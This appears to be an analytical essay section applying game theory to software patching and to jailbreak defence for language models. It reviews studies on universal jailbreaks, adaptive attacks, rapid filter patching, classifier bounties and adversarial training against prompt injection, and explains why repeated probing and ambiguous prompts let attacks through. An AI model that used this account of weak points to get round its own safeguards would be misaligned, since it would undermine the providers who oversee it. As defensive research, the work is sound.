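Google's average time between patch and attack was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, concludes that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists.

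*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, there was evidence of attacks on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue of software flaws, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120.

The two sets of figures are compatible because the two companies count from different dates, and a few flaws that attackers used long before a patch existed can make an average negative even if most attacks come later. In Garrity's figures, attackers visibly moved first for about a quarter of these flaws, and publication came first for the rest. The true share of early attacks is probably higher, since some go unnoticed.

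Defenders have meanwhile become slower to patch. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that in 2025 they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32. They fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%. The US government now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. If an organisation's computers received patches at a steady rate with a median of 43 days, about 95% would still be unpatched after three days and 28% after 80 days.

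Verizon also wrote that AI was shrinking the time available for defence from months to "mere hours", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Garrity's figures only partly support this. The median attack came sooner, but attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in his figures for 2024 and 2025. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

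### When the defender gets no signal

Defenders can't patch in response to an attack that nobody has noticed. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days before detection, and for a median of 122 days in cyber espionage cases.

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, modelled this situation as a game in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a secret key. Either can take control at any time by paying a fixed cost. Neither can see who is in control until making a move, so the defender must decide when to reset the system without knowing whether it has lost it.

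Suppose the defender resets the system every s days and the attacker takes it over every t days, where t is at least s and neither knows the other's dates. A takeover lasts s/2 days on average before the next reset, so the attacker controls the system for a share s/(2t) of the time. This share has the same form as the weaker side's share in Roberson's Blotto game, with move frequency in place of budget.

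Suppose a reset costs the defender as much as losing control for two days, and a takeover costs the attacker the value of ten days of control. The attacker then gains from a takeover only if resets are more than 20 days apart. In equilibrium, the defender resets the system every 20 days and the attacker takes it over every 100. The attacker controls the system 10% of the time, and the resets cost the defender as much as losing control for another 10%, for a total loss of 20%.

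If the defender can commit publicly to resets slightly less than 20 days apart, the attacker stays away, and the total loss falls to about 10%. Moving first halves the loss, but only if the attacker knows how often resets happen but not the dates. An attacker who knew the dates could strike just after each reset and keep control for almost 20 days at a cost of ten.

The defender can prevent this by making a reset equally likely at every moment. A takeover then lasts, on average, as long as the average interval between resets, whenever it begins. To keep the attacker out, the defender must reduce that average to ten days, and loses 20% by doing so. The defender therefore loses as much by deterring an attacker who can discover the dates of past resets as in the equilibrium above.

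Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied FlipIt to resetting passwords and replacing cryptographic keys, and *FlipThem* extends it to several resources. FlipIt assumes that a reset always restores control. This is optimistic for some of the intrusions Kutscher describes, in which malicious software routinely survived restarts and standard clean-up. Installing a patch does even less to restore control than a reset, because it closes the way in without removing attackers who have already used it.

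### Defenders who rely on each other

A company that secures its systems also protects others that depend on them. Each company may therefore invest less in security and rely on the others, which economists call *free-riding*. *Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style* (Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2023) examines how free-riding changes when several defenders invest before the attacker rather than at the same time.

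In this model, a defender's protection equals its own effort plus a weighted amount of other defenders' effort, minus a weighted amount of the attacker's. The attacker tries harder when the defenders do, to offset their extra effort. In simultaneous play, a defender takes the attacker's effort as given. A defender who moves first knows that the attacker will offset part of any increase, so it benefits less from extra effort than it would in simultaneous play.

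Other defenders' efforts also provoke the attacker. Huang and colleagues prove that if these efforts help fellow defenders only a little compared with how much they provoke the attacker, all defenders invest less when they move first. They also free-ride less, because the help they get from each other's efforts no longer outweighs the attacks those efforts provoke.

Free-riding also falls in networks where some companies only provide protection and others only receive it, however strong the dependence is. But the companies that receive it may have to invest more. Suppose a customer gets half a unit of protection from each unit of its service provider's effort. The attacker directly harms only the provider, by 0.4 per unit of his effort, and he adds 0.4 units of effort for each unit that either company invests. Each player's payoff is its benefit minus its effort. The benefit is the logarithm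 of total protection for a company and of net effort for the attacker.

| | Customer's effort | Provider's effort | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move at once | 0.15 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| Companies move first | 0.24 | 1.52 | 1.70 |

The provider invests less because it foresees the attacker's response, and the customer must make up for part of the lost protection. Huang and colleagues call such customers "exposed" free-riders. In some networks, their extra effort leads the attacker to try harder than in simultaneous play.

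The model describes general effort, such as defenders installing firewalls and an attacker developing better tools to use against every defender. It fits a single patch less well, because attackers can look for the companies that have not installed it.

### Giving defenders the first look

Attackers and defenders can both find software flaws faster with AI systems, so some developers have given such systems to defenders first, in an attempt to let them move before attackers. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release at the time. Anthropic later announced that it had extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations.

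OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar purpose. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. Approved defenders can get general models with fewer restrictions through the Daybreak Blue tier and specialised security models through the Daybreak Red tier. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and restricts it to authorised work. It has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments and open-source developers.

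A head start helps only if defenders repair flaws and customers install the patches before attackers catch up. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched open-source software and by May 22 had reported 530 serious flaws to developers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) likewise describes patching as the new bottleneck.

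Organisations that repaired their own code moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a related Anthropic product, which runs on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reports that human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanning service as fixed, and that the service automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed. These are the companies' own counts, and a finding is not necessarily a flaw that an attacker could have used.

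Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records nearly five months after Project Glasswing began. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its detailed list contained only 2,736, of which 202 were marked as fixed. Its summary page listed 421 patched flaws, and Garrity could not explain the difference. By either count, developers had fixed less than 2% of the claimed findings. They had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws with both ratings available, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the software's developers rated 51.3% as serious.

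In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier questions whether there was much of a head start. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details needed to check its claims. If attackers already have equally good tools, restricting one model does little to change the order of moves.

Even a successful head start makes patch release harder to manage. Each patch reveals a flaw to attackers, even those without the best models, and a large number of patches may lengthen the delay before customers install them. In the example with 1,000 customers, that delay is a reason to wait before releasing a patch. But once attackers have similar models, they are more likely to find the flaw on their own, which is a reason to release the patch quickly. Restricted access is most useful if developers use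 the time to make updates faster to install as well as to look for flaws.

Few flaws found with AI are known to have been attacked so far. In his report on the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 1,061 such flaws from Anthropic and other sources and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all published flaws. He concludes that AI has had a real but modest effect on exploitation. The low rate doesn't show that early access for defenders worked, because nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found and used without it.

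## Jailbreak defence for language models

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called a *prompt*. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's safeguards for all users at once, without publishing the change, whereas a software developer has to wait for customers to install a patch.

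### Targets, budgets and safeguards

The targets in this game form a grid, with a row for each kind of harmful request and a column for each way of phrasing it. An attacker who wants one answer needs only one phrasing that works, so the provider is like the Blotto defender who has to hold every target. The provider also doesn't know all the columns, because attackers keep inventing new phrasings.

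Some attackers need answers to several harmful requests. Suppose an attacker needs eight answers and has one attempt at each. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, he gets all eight 0.4% of the time. If he instead has a phrasing that is equally likely to work for all eight or for none, he gets them all half the time. Providers therefore have reason to worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) defines as strategies that consistently work on most of the target requests in a field.

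The provider's budget includes computing power, staff time and the harmless requests it wrongly refuses. A provider can always stop more attacks by refusing more requests, so a defence's success rate means little without its refusal rate.

Each safeguard corresponds roughly to one of the games in earlier sections.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Before release | Leader whose choice attackers can test |
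| Filter on prompts and answers | During every exchange, under rules fixed earlier | Leader whose choice attackers can test |
| Closer check of suspicious exchanges | Before the model finishes its answer | Reply to a binding probe |
| Review of logs, followed by a patch | Hours or weeks after an attack | Reply to a probe that does not bind |
| Rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks | Ideally before attackers find the same flaw | Race under the proportional rule |

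A prompt is a binding probe only within a single exchange. The attacker can't change it once he has sent it, but he can send a different one a moment later.

### Hosted models and released weights

Anyone with access to a hosted model can send it repeated prompts and see which ones it refuses. An attacker can learn much about the hidden rules behind the refusals this way, so the safeguards in force at any given time are in effect a visible first move. The provider can also see the attacker's prompts, so it too can move second if it keeps logs and updates its filters.

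Some developers release their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download. An attacker can then test prompts on his own computer, where the developer cannot watch him or change anything. He can also leave out any separate filter and alter the model itself. For an experiment in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) needed a model that would write attacks. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused, so they used a modified version without the refusals.

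A developer who releases a model's weights can release a safer version later, but an attacker can keep using the old one. The developer is therefore only a leader in the game, and can use what it learns from attacks to improve its next model but not to protect the copies already in circulation.

### Prompts and answers as a game tree

*A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking* (Han and Zhu, 2025) represents a whole conversation as a game tree. At the root, the attacker chooses a first prompt. The model can accept it, reject it or redirect the conversation, and after a redirection the attacker can try again. The conversation lasts for a fixed number of rounds and ends in one of three outcomes.

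| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 1 | −1 |
| Safe interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked | −1 | 1 |

The game is zero-sum, and both sides see everything that has happened so far. Han and Zhu solve it backwards from the end. Let v(h) be the defender's value after a history h of prompts and answers. At the end of the conversation, v(h) is the defender's payoff from the table. Before that,

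v(h) = max over d of min over a of v(h, d, a),

where d is the model's next answer and a is the prompt that the attacker sends after seeing it. Working back through the rounds gives each side's best move after every possible history. Han and Zhu call the result a *subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium*, which means that the strategies are optimal from every point in the conversation, including points that optimal play never reaches. The defender's ability to commit adds nothing here. In a zero-sum game where both sides see everything, it cannot gain by promising an answer that it would not want to give when the time came.

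As written, the payoffs give the defender 1 for blocking and 0 for a safe interaction. If rejecting a prompt always counts as "blocked", the defender's best strategy is to reject every prompt, including harmless ones.

A more realistic version would give the provider a loss of c for refusing an honest user and j for a jailbreak. Suppose a prompt comes from an attacker with probability p, and answering an attacker's prompt results in a jailbreak. The expected loss is then (1 − p)c from refusing and pj from answering, so the provider should refuse if p is above c/(c + j). If a jailbreak is a thousand times as bad as a wrong refusal, this threshold is about 0.1%. This version is not zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing when the provider refuses honest users. But those refusals depend only on the provider's own rules, so Kaźmierowski's method of adding one side's losses to the other side's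 payoff makes the game zero-sum again.

Real conversations have far too many branches to solve in this way, so Han and Zhu built a defence that approximates the solution. It stores prompts that have led to jailbreaks and generates possible follow-ups to prompts that seemed safe. It blocks any new prompt that is very close in meaning to a stored prompt or to a follow-up that caused a jailbreak in simulation. They tested the defence with an automated attacker on DeepSeek-V3, running each setting five times. The table shows the average number of jailbreaks by the stronger of two versions of the attacker.

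| Rounds | Without the defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defence prevents a smaller share of jailbreaks as the attack goes on, even though it has more examples by then. Over 100 rounds, it reduced jailbreaks by 42% on Qwen-Plus, 35% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% on Llama 3.1 70B.

Han and Zhu consider the defence precise because it blocked only about ten prompts per 200 rounds on the basis of simulations. But every prompt in the test came from the attacker, so the test could not show how often the defence would refuse an honest user. The attacker also used the same search procedure with and without the defence, instead of adapting to it.

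### Who leads in a conversation

Han and Zhu call the defender the leader because they define a round as the model's answer followed by the attacker's next prompt. But the conversation begins with a prompt, and if a round is a prompt followed by an answer, the attacker leads. In the same month, Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, described the user as the leader in a jailbreak. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trains one model to play both sides, also gives the attacker the first move in each round.

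All of these descriptions fit the same alternating sequence of prompts and answers. Moving the boundary between rounds doesn't change the game tree or the payoffs, so it can't change the value of the game. The descriptions differ in substance only if they involve different assumptions about what each side has seen and what it can still change.

Although a language model answers after reading a prompt, it does not fully move second, because its training and filters have already settled how it will respond to each prompt, apart from some randomness. Its answers carry out a commitment that the provider made earlier. The model also responds to the wording of the prompt without access to the sender's purpose. If it could always identify a harmful request, it would lose nothing, like the guard who hears a binding probe in time. In a game tree, harmful and harmless prompts that the safeguards cannot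 tell apart belong to one information set, so the model has to treat them alike. Han and Zhu's assumption that both sides see everything leaves out this problem, which is a large part of what makes jailbreaks possible.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A developer can test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks or let attackers study the defence first. The fixed list represents attackers who chose their moves without seeing the defence, but attackers can test a deployed model. In the guard game, a guard who always stands at A would stop a recorded attack on A but lose 1 to an attacker who could see him.

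Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most of twelve published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, found that attacks on models with no memory of earlier rounds succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first turn, but 8% to 19% over 15 rounds.

Repetition alone could explain much of that second result. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 14% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 63% of the time. Randomness protected the defender in the guard game because the attacker struck only once, but when a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker, each new random draw is another chance to succeed.

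### Patching from a few examples

A provider can make later jailbreak attempts harder by learning from failed attempts or from the first successful ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as an alternative to seeking a defence that never fails, because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

Peng and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on three models, each with a filter that checked prompts before they reached the model. The defender received a few successful examples of each kind of attack. Another language model generated about 1,000 similar examples from these, and the defender used the generated examples to update its safeguards. The researchers then measured how often new attacks of the same kinds succeeded, how often unseen variants succeeded, and how often the updated system refused ordinary queries.

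The best of five methods retrained the filter on the generated examples and harmless queries. Given one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unseen variants. A method that looked for fixed patterns of text also worked well on the same kinds of attack, but noticeably less well on variants. Without the generated examples, the retrained filter let through an average of 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

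All five methods increased refusals of ordinary queries, though retraining the filter did so only slightly. That increase may have been small partly because the harmless training queries came from the same collection as the test queries, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. A provider whose users ask different kinds of questions might see more wrong refusals.

A 93.6% reduction in the success rate slows an attacker more than it shuts them out. A variant that worked half the time before the patch would work about 3% of the time afterwards, so the attacker would need 31 attempts on average instead of two. This resembles the reactive defence of Barth and colleagues, which never blocks an attack but makes well-used routes more expensive.

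Peng and colleagues wrote the unseen variants in advance, so they measured how well a patch generalises but not how long it lasts once attackers try to get around it. They note that attackers who know the method may find weaknesses specific to it. Jain and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the attacker adapts and the defender does not. Neither study lets both sides adapt in turn, as they would with a hosted model.

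### Patching in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a filter on live traffic. When staff confirm a new threat, the system generates about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, checks them, and retrains the filter on them and on examples kept from earlier threats. It releases the new version only if it does well on the new threat and has not become much worse on any old one.

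With the automated system, an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours and could handle three or four threats a month. In two months, the automated system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language with little training data, in which the models that generate the examples are weak.

Six of the threats were tested in detail. Three are new ways of phrasing requests, which correspond to new columns in the grid, and three are new kinds of harmful content, which correspond to new rows. The table shows the results for one of each, on test sets that contain both harmful messages and similar harmless ones.

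| | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling, original filter | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling, after the update | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| New phrasing, original filter | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| New phrasing, after the update | 97.7% | 1.7% |

In the second case, the original filter already caught nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking two thirds of the harmless messages with the same phrasing. The update helped by reducing these wrong refusals rather than by stopping more attacks. A patch can do this if it teaches the filter what harmless messages of the new kind look like. After all six updates, the filter scored slightly higher on five of six general tests and slightly lower on the other. These tests penalise both missed attacks and wrong refusals.

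Sangfor provided the system, most of the test data and some of the authors, so independent confirmation would be valuable, although the filter did well on three sets of attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from other researchers' work. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not address attacks spread over a long conversation.

The 16 to 24 hours also begin only when staff start to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time taken to detect it. To find new kinds of harmful content, the system looks for groups of conversations unlike anything in its training data, and alerts staff when a group has at least 30 members. Detection therefore takes longer when attackers make fewer attempts. If they have 100 such conversations a day, it takes about seven hours. If they have two a day, it takes 15 days, which is most of the total delay.

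*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for statistically unusual prompts and updates its filter from them. It was updated for ten kinds of attack in sequence and, when tested on each kind just after the update for it, stopped 98% of attacks on average. When Ming and colleagues tried this method, it never reacted to two of their three new kinds of harmful content, because the wording looked ordinary. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead collects published attacks and research at intervals the user can set, such as weekly or monthly. Its users can learn from attacks on other companies before they are attacked themselves, but attackers can read the same publications and need not wait for the next scheduled update.

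### Better filters and paid testers

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow. Cunningham and colleagues tested several versions designed to stop requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered bounties to testers, who tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight such requests. A strategy counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

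| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Queries refused in normal use | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version uses little computing power because it decides where to spend it after seeing a first signal. A check that adds very little computation, based on calculations the model already makes, runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a more demanding filter, which can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. The check works like an alarm that tells a guard where to go. Unlike a guard, the filter can respond without leaving another target open, as long as the provider has enough computing power. An attacker who sets off false alarms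 then raises the provider's bill without making it easier to get an attack through.

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk flaws, but testers found only one in 198,000 attempts, which is too few for a precise comparison. If flaws turned up at random at the previous generation's rate, testers would find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate, which is better evidence of progress. The bounty terms and the questions also changed between some of the tests.

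The final version refuses 0.05% of queries, a large improvement on the 0.38% that Anthropic's first published version refused. The improvement over the previous generation in the table is smaller, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. These figures count every refused query, including real attacks, so the share of honest users who are wrongly refused is lower still.

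Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk flaw. None of them found a strategy that worked on all eight requests. Testers in the bounty programme found no such strategy for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can help the provider find flaws before attackers do, but its results only show what the participating testers could do, and a better-equipped attacker may do better.

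### Training attacker and defender together

Before release, a provider can also train one model to attack and another to resist. Each time the attacking model finds a weakness, the provider trains the defending model to correct it. The provider therefore moves second many times during this training, but once the defending model is in use, it stays fixed until the next update, and the provider is again the first mover.

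The attacker and defender models can train in turns or at the same time. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), one model stays fixed while the other trains, and they swap after a set number of steps. Paulus and colleagues train both at once because they consider taking turns inefficient and possibly unstable. The risk of instability is similar to that for the defender who moved its whole budget after every attack.

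Paulus and colleagues also argue that the training game should not be zero-sum. If the attacking model were rewarded for anything bad for the defender, it could succeed by making the defender write gibberish, which is useless to a real attacker. They instead reward the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Unlike in Han and Zhu's game, refusing harmless requests therefore counts against the defender, so refusing everything is no longer a good strategy.

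Paulus and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their game has a single Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on the defender having a best answer to each prompt, regardless of how the attacker chooses prompts. However, it again assumes perfect information, letting that answer depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful. A deployed model sees only the prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often attackers use it, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. In experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, Paulus and colleagues report that their method made the defender both safer and more helpful.

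In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training on a much larger scale at OpenAI. Their training games include jailbreaks, but they used the attacking model mainly to protect GPT-5.6 against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material such as a web page to take control of a model that reads it. The attacker repeatedly found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker switched to another. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker that did not learn.

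GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a 2025 collection written by people, after the researchers corrected one grading error. Its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on groups of strong attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of its training. When the attacking model could test GPT-5.6 repeatedly in new scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded. That model also produced the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so an attacker with a different style might succeed more often. The perfect score on the 2025 collection is the weakest evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle future attacks, because the people who wrote that collection could not have tested their attacks on it.

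### Probing a hosted model

For hosted models, the evidence on when reacting to a probe helps is uneven, and is clearest on whether a probe commits the attacker to a particular attack. Anthropic's testers made about 1.7 million attempts on its four systems, and after a failed attempt they could still try another phrasing or another request. A provider could make probing harder by suspending accounts, but how much this helps depends on how easily attackers can open new ones, which tests of filters do not measure.

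The evidence on whether a patch comes in time is incomplete. Ming and colleagues show that a company can update a filter within a day of starting to confirm a threat, but not how long threats go unnoticed or how much harm they do in the meantime. The acceptable delay also depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues point out that patching suits low-stakes failures, because in some fields a single answer may cause a disaster.

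Attackers can easily check whether a patch has affected them by resending an old prompt. They see the new result but not the rule behind it, so they still have to search for another way through. There is no figure for how long that search takes. To measure it, a provider would have to let attackers keep working after each update and record how their success rate recovers. A test on variants written beforehand might not distinguish a patch that holds for a month from one that holds for an hour.

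A provider can check a suspected threat before changing anything, so it can choose not to react. Reacting to a false alarm also need not weaken the rest of the defence, because a filter can learn about a new threat without forgetting the old ones. Sangfor's system keeps examples of earlier threats in its training data, and after six updates its filter still scored above 96 out of 100 on all five of the earlier threats that Ming and colleagues tested.

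Staff time is harder to increase. Ming and colleagues keep a person in the loop partly to prevent attackers from feeding the system misleading examples, but their results come from real threats, not deliberate attempts to mislead it. If dismissing a false alarm took as long as confirming a real threat, about two hours, a team with 40 hours a week could check only 20 alarms. If an attacker could easily trigger more than that each week, the provider would have to either delay its response to real threats or update its filter on examples that nobody had checked.
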